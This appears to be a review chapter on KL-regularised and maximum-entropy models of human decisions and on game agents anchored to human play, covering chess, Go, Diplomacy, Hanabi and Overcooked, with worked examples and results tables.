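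This shortcut biases choices towards the default. For example, with a uniform default and two options whose rewards differ by β, the model chooses the better option only 73% of the time. Piray and Daw suggest that such biases could explain slips and habits that people find hard to override. In the replanning simulations, the model solves tasks that people and animals can solve, but this is weaker evidence than a match with how often people make each choice.

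The model also makes a distinctive mistake when actions have uncertain results. In one simulated task, one path leads to a gamble with equal chances of a reward of 10 or −10, and another leads to a place with a higher average reward. The model chooses the gamble because, much like the naive inference described earlier, it plans as if it could control the outcome. Checking whether people make the same mistake would be a more demanding test of the theory.

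### Other reasons for random choice

People may also appear to choose at random because they are unsure what others will do. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) studies players who always choose the best response to their beliefs, but whose beliefs about the other players are noisy. In several types of game, this theory can make predictions similar to those of quantal response equilibrium. Their predictions differ in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best whatever a player believes. Noisy beliefs alone therefore cannot explain why 20–25% of people cooperated, but random errors or generosity can.

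Randomness can even be the best strategy. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, imagine a cookie hidden in one of two jars. A searcher uses the same policy on every attempt until they find it. If p(a) is the probability that the cookie is in jar a, the expected number of attempts is

Σ p(a) / π(a)

The policy that minimises this sum makes π(a) proportional to the square root of p(a). It is also the maximum-entropy policy for a reward of ½ log p(a) with β at 1. If the left jar has the cookie with probability 0.8, the searcher should look there two thirds of the time and will need 1.8 attempts on average. Someone who always looks in the left jar will never find the cookie if it is in the right one.

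The proof assumes that the searcher does not learn from failed attempts. A person who remembers which jar was empty would try the left jar, then the right one if needed, and would average only 1.2 attempts. The result therefore explains random choice best when people cannot tell what they have already tried or whether it worked.

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that a maximum-entropy policy does as well as possible against an opponent who sees the policy and then changes the rewards within certain limits. Some randomness protects a player because a predictable one is easier to exploit. But the limits come from the entropy bonus itself, and real opponents need not stay within them.

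Eysenbach and Levine (2021) later extended the argument to changes in the environment. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, they trained agents to push an object to a goal and then placed an obstacle in the way. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got past the obstacle, while the ordinary agent almost always hit it. Under their proof, an agent must train on a more pessimistic version of a given reward to earn that reward reliably in a changed environment. The protection also requires a fairly large entropy bonus. These results give people a possible reason to vary their behaviour, but they are not evidence that people vary it for that reason.

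### What one penalty weight leaves out

Some human behaviour does not follow an exponential at any fixed β. The 2019 paper cites many experiments on probability matching, in which people choose each option in proportion to how well it pays. If one option pays a point 70% of the time and the other 30%, a matcher chooses the first 70% of the time. The logit rule gives the same result when β is 0.47, but if the payment rates change to 90% and 10%, β must fall to 0.36 to produce matching. Matching and maximum entropy are equivalent only if the reward is the logarithm of the payoff.

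Attitudes to risk need a separate parameter, because changing β makes choices more or less random but cannot make a safe payoff more attractive than a gamble with the same average payoff. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) studied games in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. Quantal response equilibrium explained people's choices very well once it included risk aversion. The estimated risk aversion was similar across the games and close to estimates from auctions and lotteries, which suggests that the extra parameter describes something real.

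People also don't always prefer simple behaviour. Lai and Gershman point to evidence that in some games without an explicit reward, people prefer to keep more control over what happens. This requires more complex policies, whereas a penalty for complexity predicts a preference for simpler ones.

People also differ in how complex their policies are. In Lai and Gershman's experiment, those with more complex policies in one task tended to have them in the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. The researchers could not tell whether these differences reflected ability or willingness to make an effort. In either case, a single β fitted to everyone's choices would make some people look more habitual than they are and others less.

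## Planning with a human anchor in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Planning ahead makes a policy cloned from chess players stronger, but it also makes the policy's moves less human if the planning only maximises the chance of winning. Jacob and colleagues planned with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy, which serves as a human anchor. In chess and Go, the resulting agents were stronger than the cloned policies and better at predicting human moves. For these two games, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard algorithm that already contains such a penalty. Diplomacy needed a new algorithm because its players all move at once.

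### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The search uses two neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates the game's result from a given position, on a scale of −1 (loss) to 1 (win). A policy network trained on human games serves as the human anchor, π₀.

The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each round of the search, called a playout, has three steps:

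1. The program follows the tree down from the current position, choosing the move with the highest score at each point.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the value network on it.
3. It updates the average value and the visit count of every move on the path, treating a good result for one player as a bad one for the other.

The score of a move a in step 1 is

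Q(a) + c π₀(a) √N / ( 1 + n(a) )

Here Q(a) is the average value of the playouts that went through move a, n(a) is the number of those playouts, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second, scaled by the constant c, favours moves that people often play and that the search has rarely tried. After the last playout, the program either samples a move with probability proportional to its visit count or plays the most visited move.

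### The penalty inside the search

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit counts approximate the solution of a KL-regularised objective. They add one imaginary visit to each of the k legal moves, which avoids dividing by zero. The share of visits that a move has received is then

π̂(a) = ( 1 + n(a) ) / ( k + N )

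and the score in step 1 becomes

Q(a) + λ π₀(a) / π̂(a), where λ = c √N / ( k + N )

Now consider a policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL( π₀ ‖ π )

The derivative of the objective with respect to π(a) is Q(a) + λ π₀(a)/π(a). The score is the same expression with the visit shares in place of π. Each playout therefore goes to the move where an extra visit improves the objective fastest, and the visit shares follow the best policy as the search continues.

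The divergence here averages over the anchor's moves, so this is the reversed penalty. Its solution has the form given earlier for this penalty, with λ in place of β and Q(a) in place of the reward. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on its own values and less on the anchor. The objective needs a minus sign, because the plus sign printed by Jacob and colleagues would reward distance from the anchor. Their main text also mistakenly gives a weight that grows with √N.

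Suppose a position has three legal moves. People play A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the search values these moves at 0, 0.2 and −0.5. With 49 visits, the best policy depends on c as follows.

| c | λ | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 59% | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 18% | 81% | 1% |

If the values stay fixed and c is 2, the selection rule gives A 23 of 49 visits, B 25 and C one. These shares of 47%, 51% and 2% are close to the exact solution. Raising the visits to 800 with c still at 2 lowers λ to 0.07, which has about the same effect as reducing c to 0.5.

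Grill and colleagues prove that, with fixed values, every visit share is within (k − 1)/(k + N) of the exact solution. This bound is 0.04 in the example, but it rises to 0.37 with 30 legal moves and 49 visits, which guarantees very little. Short searches also produce coarse probabilities and leave many moves unvisited. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts with the exact solution and got better results on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few playouts per move.

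The penalty keeps play human-like only if the anchor is human. AlphaZero's anchor is a network that learns from the program's own searches. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents KLENT, which trains without search and updates the policy directly, using both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. KLENT was about as efficient as search-based training in two small chess-like games and much more efficient in Othello, Hex and 9×9 Go. Without the entropy bonus, the policy's entropy fell almost to zero in one of the chess-like games, so the KL penalty towards the agent's own recent policy was not enough to preserve variety there.

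### Predicting human moves in chess and Go

The chess experiments started from Maia, a family of networks that *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced to predict the moves of players at different levels. Each network learned from Lichess games between players with similar Elo ratings, which measure strength from results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points. The Maia network for 1900-rated players was least accurate on the moves of 1100-rated players, but it still predicted 46% of them correctly, which matched the conventional engines' best result at any level.

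Maia did not use tree search, because search tended to make its predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues tried a different range of settings and found that search made predictions better. They ran 50 playouts per move, using Maia for chess and a network trained on professional games for Go. The table shows the top-1 accuracy and how the searching program scored against the same network without search.

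| c | Chess, players rated 1900: accuracy | Chess: score against no search | Go professionals: accuracy | Go: score against no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Four of the five settings improved both accuracy and strength. The two conflict only when the penalty is already weak, where reducing c further wins more games but makes predictions of human play less accurate. The gains in accuracy are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 percentage points.

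Jacob and colleagues also measured the average log-probability of the human moves, which tests the whole distribution rather than only the top move. They used the exact solution instead of visit counts, because a short search sometimes gives the human move no visits, which makes its log-probability minus infinity. At the best setting, the search gave the human move about 2% more probability than Maia did in chess, and about 3% more than the network without search did in Go.

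Maia's strongest network plays well below the level of the 1900-rated players it imitates. Search should narrow that gap, but Jacob and colleagues measured their agents' strength only in games between programs.

### Planning when everyone moves at once

Tree search assumes that players take turns and see each other's moves. In Diplomacy, seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them together. The best orders depend on what the others will do, so a player may need to randomise to avoid being predictable.

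Algorithms for such games usually simulate many rounds of the same decision. One of them, Hedge, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with how well it would have done in earlier rounds. Jacob and colleagues added a human anchor and called the result piKL-hedge. Each player maximises

u(π) − λ KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where u(π) is the expected reward given the other players' policies. The divergence is in the usual direction this time, which made the theory easier, and they did not find the choice critical in practice.

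After t rounds, the player's next policy is proportional to

exp( ( η S(a) + tλη log π₀(a) ) / ( 1 + tλη ) )

Here S(a) is the total reward action a would have earned against the moves the other players made, and η is a learning rate. The proofs use this form. The printed algorithm counts t one step ahead, which changes the early rounds slightly but makes no difference in the long run.

Suppose a player can support an ally's attack or hold. Supporting earns 1 if the ally attacks and 0 otherwise, while holding always earns 0.4. People support 60% of the time, λ is 0.5 and η is 1. Before the first round S and t are zero, so the player chooses each action half the time. If the ally then attacks, S becomes 1 for supporting and 0.4 for holding. The exponents are

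- Support: (1 + 0.5 log 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.50
- Hold: (0.4 + 0.5 log 0.4) / 1.5 = −0.04

and the next policy supports 63% of the time.

Over more rounds, the 1 in the denominator matters less, and the formula approaches the tilted policy for the average reward. If the ally attacks in half the rounds, supporting earns 0.5 on average, and the player ends up supporting 65% of the time. Plain Hedge would move towards always supporting, however small the advantage. piKL-hedge finally plays the average of its policies over all rounds.

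Jacob and colleagues prove that after T rounds the divergence of this average from the anchor is at most

( R/T + D ) / λ

where D is the range of possible rewards. R is the player's regret, which is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight, after penalties. With a suitable learning rate R grows only like log T, so the bound approaches D/λ. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, which makes the limit 10 nats when λ is 0.1. But if the least likely action has a probability of one in a thousand under the anchor, no policy can diverge from it by more than 6.9 nats. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee human-like play at the values of λ used in the experiments.

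The other main result is for two-player zero-sum games, where the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. At that equilibrium, neither player could gain more than λ log(1/p) in the original game by switching policy, where p is the smallest probability in either player's anchor and λ is the same for both. With p at 1%, this bound is 0.46 for λ = 0.1 and 0.005 for λ = 0.001. With a uniform anchor, the method finds a quantal response equilibrium. The equilibrium guarantee does not cover Diplomacy, which has seven players and rewards cooperation.

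### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues used the version of Diplomacy without messages between players. On each turn, a network trained on human games proposed up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, and a value network, also trained on human games, estimated the outcome of each combination. The agents then looked for an equilibrium of this one-turn game. Because every agent chose from these proposals, even the one that searched without a penalty could not make moves completely unlike a human's.

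The researchers measured accuracy on 226 human games and strength in 700 games against six copies of the imitator. An agent as strong as the imitator would average one seventh of the score, or 14%.

With λ at 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator and scored roughly 20%, 1.4 times the imitator's score. With λ at 0.001, it beat the unregularised searches by about 5% on score and 6% on accuracy. Earlier agents that used reinforcement learning were much worse at predicting human orders, and two of them matched only 29% and 38%.

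In a further test, each game drew its seven players at random from a pool of eight agents, some human-like and some not. The agent with λ at 0.001 averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for regret matching, an unregularised search that used the same networks, and 7.9% for the imitator. The lead over regret matching is small given that both averages have standard errors of 0.7 points, so there is much better evidence that search improves on imitation alone than that adding an anchor improves search.

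### Why strength and accuracy can rise together

Search can make a chess imitator more accurate because strong players calculate. The imitator learns which moves look natural, but one of these may lose a piece three moves later. A player rated 1900 will often see this and play another move, so search corrects a move that is both weak and untypical of that player.

Jacob and colleagues report several results that fit this explanation. At the best setting for each level, search raised accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. For 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in the longest games, although the estimate for long games is imprecise. Stronger players' moves also fitted a lower c, as expected if they respond to smaller differences in value.

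The anchor can also help search by making it less likely to exploit errors in the value network, a problem that also arises with learned reward models. In Diplomacy, these errors are probably largest in positions that people rarely reach, and the anchor makes those positions less likely. The agent also needs to predict the other players. If they are human-like, planning against human-like policies should work better than planning against an equilibrium that doesn't account for how people play. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the anchor helps in a population that includes human-like agents, but they did not separate this effect from the effect of value errors.

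It is less clear why piKL-hedge did not predict people better than imitation did in Diplomacy. One possible reason is that the search looked only one turn ahead. An earlier Diplomacy agent simulated a few turns before applying its value network, which seemed to give better estimates, but Jacob and colleagues left this step out of their main experiments to save computation. Another possibility is that Diplomacy, like the four-way stop, has several workable conventions, and only the human data show which one people use. In that case imitation already captures the most useful information, and search mainly makes the agent stronger.

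### Better imitation without search

Since 2022, better imitation has raised accuracy at predicting human chess moves by more than search did. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate Maia networks with one model that takes both players' ratings as input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) treated a game as a text whose words are moves. Its model, Allie, learned from 91 million games and also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which represents each square of the board separately and uses the previous seven positions as well as the current one.

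The table compares these models on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games. It also includes GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
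| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

The largest Maia-3 is more accurate than Allie with search and has less than a quarter of the parameters. Part of the improvement over Maia comes from using recent positions as input, which Maia and Maia-2 do not do. Monroe and colleagues found that this helped substantially. The current position contains almost everything needed to choose the best move, but a person's earlier moves also reveal their plans.

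A network that plays well without search does not necessarily play like a person, because that depends on the games it learns from. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that the strongest networks without search play at human master level, and most of these learn from engines. Monroe and colleagues trained the same type of network on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, and it became a strong engine.

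### Where search still helps

Search adds little to Allie's average accuracy but a lot to its strength against good players. Zhang and colleagues had it play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess, set to play at each opponent's rating. One version used 50 playouts for every move, and another averaged 50 but varied the number in proportion to how long a person would think.

| Version | Average gap from opponents' rating | Performance against players rated 2500 |
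|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 playouts per move | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie, playouts follow predicted thinking time | 49 | 2528 |

An agent with a 49-point advantage should score about 57%. Both kinds of search left accuracy at 55.9%, so the extra strength did not make the moves less human by that measure. Search improved accuracy only for players rated about 2300 or higher. The opponents knew they were playing a program, so their comments that Allie felt human are weak evidence.

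*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses a strong engine to improve predictions of elite players' moves. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, the engine Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. The method has no reward to maximise and no KL penalty. The small network initially leaves Maia-3's probabilities unchanged and learns to use the engine's evaluations only where they help predict human moves.

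In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. To check that the engine was responsible, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with engine evaluations and one without. The version without them was only about 0.5% better than Maia-3 in log-probability, while the engine evaluations added a further 9.6% for players above 3000. The benefit was largest where Maia-3's top predicted move failed tactically and the player avoided it. This group had only 105 players, but predictions improved for 91% of them.

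Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800. However, Carlson ran the engine only on these players' slower games, and most of the data came from fast games, so the small gain does not show that search is useless at that level. The Go results are a better guide to the effect of skill. Engine evaluations improved predictions for professionals by about 2% and made almost no difference for strong amateurs. The gain was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it probably does not come from players memorising modern engines' recommendations.

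Carlson also found that between 76% and 98% of the moves initially collected from accounts rated above 3000 came from declared engines or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A model trained on this data without filtering would be a poor human anchor because it would mostly imitate computers.

### Imitating mistakes

A human-like model has to reproduce people's errors, but it may not make them for the same reasons. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies positions where Maia-2 makes a serious mistake when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating. The network therefore still represents the threat at a low rating, even when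 its predicted move does not address it.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into moves. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves on new positions of this kind from 14% to 83%. Further training for reward could therefore remove an anchor's human mistakes quickly, because the network already contains much of the knowledge needed to avoid them. The result does not show that Maia-2 has this unused knowledge at low rating settings in every position, because they used a separate layer for each concept and chose positions that the model could already solve at its highest rating.

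## Training agents to play alongside people in Diplomacy and Hanabi

piKL-hedge uses the human anchor only while planning a move, and its networks learn from human games. Researchers at Meta later kept the anchor during self-play training as well, and tested the resulting agents with people. In a Diplomacy tournament, two of these agents had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. A related agent did well with strangers in the card game Hanabi. The games with people don't clearly isolate the effect of the penalty, so most of the evidence for it comes from games between programs.

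### Why self-play reaches conventions that people don't share

In balanced two-player games like chess, ideal self-play finds a policy that doesn't lose on average to anyone, whether or not it resembles human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this guarantee doesn't hold in games that reward cooperation, even with unlimited computation.

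Suppose one player sees which of five boxes holds a prize and can show a partner one of five coloured cards. There are 120 ways to match colours to boxes, and each always wins if both players use it. Self-play will find one of these codes, but the reward does not favour the one people use. With a human partner, an agent that settled on a code at random would find the prize 20% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. More computation would not help, because the agent already always wins with its own copies. Similarly, an agent that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not arrive at English.

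Diplomacy without messages has conventions too, because players signal their intentions through their orders. DORA, an earlier agent that learned by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly with other kinds of players in the full game. Two equally strong agents trained separately can each look very weak among copies of the other. Starting from a clone of human players is not enough to prevent this. The agent DNVI started that way, but its moves drifted away from human play as training continued.

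### Expecting a mixture of players

A single penalty weight treats every player as equally willing to depart from the human anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a distribution over weights and called the method DiL-piKL, short for distributional lambda piKL. On each turn the agent works as follows:

1. As in piKL-hedge, the policy network proposes orders for each player and the value network estimates their results.
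2. In every round of the search, each player draws a weight λ at random and chooses orders from its current policy for that weight.
3. Each player updates the average reward of its possible orders, given what the others chose, and adjusts its policies by the same rule as piKL-hedge.
4. After the last round, the agent plays from its policy for a low weight fixed in advance.

The search looks for an equilibrium in which each type of player has the best policy, after the penalty, against the mixture of other types. During games, λ was 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 with equal probability.

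A mixture makes different predictions from any single weight. Suppose the clone makes a blunder 20% of the time, and the blunder lowers the player's score by 0.1 on Diplomacy's scale of 0 to 1. By the formula for the tilted policy, a player with λ at 0.1 makes it 8.4% of the time, and players with the lower weights almost never do. The average over the mixture is 2.1%, which a single weight of 0.041 also gives. But if the blunder lowers the score by 0.2, the mixture predicts it 0.8% of the time and the single weight only 0.2%. The mixture therefore predicts more large mistakes by human players.

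The agent itself plays with λ = 0.0001. At that weight, an extra 0.001 in expected score is enough to justify an order to which the clone assigns a probability 22,000 times lower than the alternative. The anchor therefore barely restricts the agent's choice among the proposed orders. It mainly affects which orders the network proposes and how the agent expects others to behave. The exception is the first turn, when all the weights are higher and the agent plays with λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like human ones.

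The other players in the search don't know the agent's weight, so they respond to it as an unknown member of the mixture. This is closer to the real situation than two simpler approaches. The first sets every weight near zero, so the search looks for an ordinary equilibrium and ignores human habits. The second sets the agent's weight to zero and everyone else's very large, so the agent learns the best response to the clone and relies on other players to make all of the clone's mistakes.

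Bakhtin and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games the policies themselves, not only their average over all rounds, converge to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. Neither this result nor the piKL-hedge result covers seven-player Diplomacy.

### How the search trains the networks

The policy and value networks start as clones trained on about 46,000 human games from the website webDiplomacy. The clone learns only from orders by players in the top half of the ratings. A frozen copy of the clone's policy remains the anchor throughout training.

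The agent then plays against itself and runs the search on every turn. The policy network learns to predict the policies that the search finds. The value network learns to match a target that looks one turn ahead:

target for V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′)

Here a is a combination of orders for all seven players, σ(a) is the probability the search assigns to it, and s′ is the position it leads to. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Better value estimates improve the next search, and its results improve both networks.

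During self-play, the agent chooses its orders using a randomly drawn weight, and the policy network also learns from random weights. The network therefore proposes both typical human orders and more calculated ones, and training covers the positions that result from both. The value network's estimates assume competent human-like play. If it were trained on the clone's games alone, its estimates would assume too many later blunders and be wrong in positions that need accurate defence.

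Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents this way. They trained Diplodocus-High with weights of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with weights of 0.0001 and 0.1. Both agents used the same search settings during games, so they differed only in training.

### The Diplomacy tournament

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous, and four agents played 50 games each. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. A player's score was the square of the number of supply centres they held, divided by the sum of these squares for all players. Seven equally skilled players would each average 14%.

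| Participant | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot, a best response to the clone | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA, self-play without human data | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins are standard errors. The Elo ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and adjusts for opponents' strength and starting country. The two Diplodocus agents also had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Two people scored higher, but one averaged 35% over only two games and the other scored 29% in a single game.

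The differences at the top are smaller than the standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. It is good evidence that Diplodocus plays at expert level among these participants, and that DORA, which was trained without human data, does not. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended games too early during roughly the first 80, which adds some uncertainty.

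### Which parts of the method mattered

Games between programs gave more precise comparisons. The seven players in each game were drawn at random from a pool of eight baseline agents and the agent under test.

| Agent | Main difference from Diplodocus | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | – | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | – | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | No anchor, but self-play keeps using the clone to propose orders | 20% |
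| BRBot | Trains only against the clone | 18% |
| DNVI | No anchor after starting from the clone | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Imitation networks and unpenalised search, with no self-play training | 14% |
| DORA | No human data | 13% |

The standard errors are about one percentage point, so Diplodocus clearly leads. DNVI-NPU's advantage over DNVI suggests that limiting drift from human play helps even without a KL penalty. But five of the eight baseline agents used DiL-piKL, so the pool may favour an agent whose training assumed such players.

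Using DiL-piKL during games improved scores greatly when the networks had also been trained with it, but brought little or no improvement when they had been trained only by imitation. As Diplodocus-High trained, its score against human-like agents rose substantially and it remained good at predicting human orders.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot scores lower because it plays as if people will make the clone's worst mistakes, and because it overfits to the clone's peculiarities. Comments from three experts are consistent with this. Each expert reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent had played. One noted that BRBot offered to cooperate with everyone, which signalled nothing, and another noted that many of its support orders made no sense.

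All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which one. One expert thought Diplodocus-Low was exceptional, while another called it very weak. The experts saw different games, and seven games may be too few to judge an agent's usual behaviour.

### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. According to Meta AI (2022), it first predicts every player's orders from its conversations with them, and predicts what the others expect it to do. piKL then looks for better policies that stay close to these predictions. The anchor therefore depends on the dialogue. For example, a player's promise to support an attack can raise the predicted probability of that order. A language model then writes messages that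 serve the resulting plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) reports that Cicero averaged more than twice the human players' score over 40 games in an anonymous online league, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results come from the whole system, including its language model, so they do not measure the contribution of the KL penalty.

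### Modelling Hanabi players at several levels

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team earns a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, but three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Hints often also have a conventional meaning, such as "play this card now". *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) notes that one self-play method averages 24.61 points, but that agents trained by self-play often do badly with new teammates.

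A common alternative is to clone human players and train an agent to score as highly as possible with the clone. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that the clone often plays worse than the people it imitates, so the agent gets little practice with strong partners. They add that the agent may learn strange moves that make the clone play better but would confuse a person. Their method, piKL3, addresses these problems by building a better model of human players, training a partner for that model, and then adding search during games.

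To build the player model, the researchers trained a clone on about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. They then generated 250,000 new games in which each player searched for good moves with a penalty for departing from the clone. The penalty's weight, λ, varied from game to game and centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10. These values are much larger than in Diplomacy, partly because Hanabi scores go up to 25 instead of 1. They trained a new network on these games with the approximate weight as an input, so it could imitate players of different strengths. Playing with itself, the new network averaged 21.8 points at the highest weight and 22.7 at the lowest, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.

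The agent then learned to play with this model. In each situation, it chose the action a that maximises

Q(a) + λ log π₀(a)

where π₀ is the original clone and λ is 0.1. If the clone gives one action a probability of 50% and another 0.1%, the agent takes the unusual action only if it is worth at least 0.62 points more. This rule always takes the best penalised action instead of sampling from the tilted policy. Its Q values also leave out future penalties, so it has the one-step form of the penalty described earlier.

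During games with people, the agent also ran a search with a strong penalty for departing from its trained policy. The search was mainly a safeguard against serious mistakes in situations that had not come up in training.

### Results with Hanabi players

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers to play with a human expert, piKL3 and an ordinary best response to the clone, in random order. The testers didn't know which partner they had and had no chance to agree on conventions.

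| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The total includes two newcomers. Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts, but the standard errors are 1.3 to 1.5 points. piKL3's 2.6-point lead over the experts is therefore suggestive, and its 0.5-point lead over the ordinary best response is negligible.

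Experts did much better with each other than with either agent. They share well-known conventions, and many of them play on other websites, so the training data may represent them poorly. A human anchor can only give an agent the conventions of the people in the training data.

In another experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097). They reached the maximum of 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the ordinary best response (p = 0.058). Both results favour piKL3, but neither meets the usual 5% significance threshold. Hu and colleagues lacked the budget to test the three parts of the method separately with people, so it is unclear which part produced any improvement.

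The ordinary best response averaged 23.2 points with the clone it trained with, but only 16.7 with the testers, so a high score with a simulated person can be misleading. Dizdarević and colleagues have since built a public test with more robust stand-ins for people. They cloned players from more than 100,000 two-player games and about 46,500 three-player games, then improved the clones by self-play with the reversed KL penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues use for driving. Developers can download 3,079 of the games but can reach the stand-ins only through a controlled service, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to them. All the recorded players used one family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this family includes many playing styles, but the test can't show how an agent would do with people who don't use those conventions.

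### Varied partners without human data

Another approach is to train an agent with many different simulated partners and hope that some resemble people. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) used entropy to create this variety in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen.

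They trained a population of five agents. Each agent practised with a copy of itself and earned a bonus for actions that were rare across the population:

r(s, a) − α log π̄(a|s)

Here π̄ is the average of the five policies, and α is the weight of the bonus. On average, the bonus equals α times the entropy of π̄. A final agent then trained with this population and earlier versions of its members, most often with the partners that were hardest for it to work with.

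The entropy of the average policy reflects both differences between agents and randomness within each agent. Suppose a cook can walk around a counter to the left or to the right. If one agent always goes left and another always goes right, the average policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If both agents choose at random, the entropy and the bonus are the same, although the population now contains only one kind of partner.

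In one kitchen, the population's published entropy rose from 0.99 nats without the bonus to 1.79 at the highest weights, the maximum for the game's six actions. Five agents that each always took a single action could reach only 1.61, so the agents must have acted partly at random. The researchers' video also shows less predictable behaviour, including a cook throwing an onion to a random spot.

The final agent nevertheless scored higher on average across five kitchens, when playing with people recruited online, than agents trained by four other methods that used no human data. It scored about as high as two people playing together. When its partner was a model trained to imitate people, removing either the entropy bonus or the emphasis on difficult partners from its training lowered its scores.

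More recent results are less favourable to maximum-entropy training. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods with 73 people in two kitchens. Their own method trains an agent with a population of partners in many randomly generated kitchens, and also teaches it to predict what will happen next. This agent scored significantly higher than the maximum-entropy agent and the four others, even though it had never trained in the two test kitchens and most of the others had.

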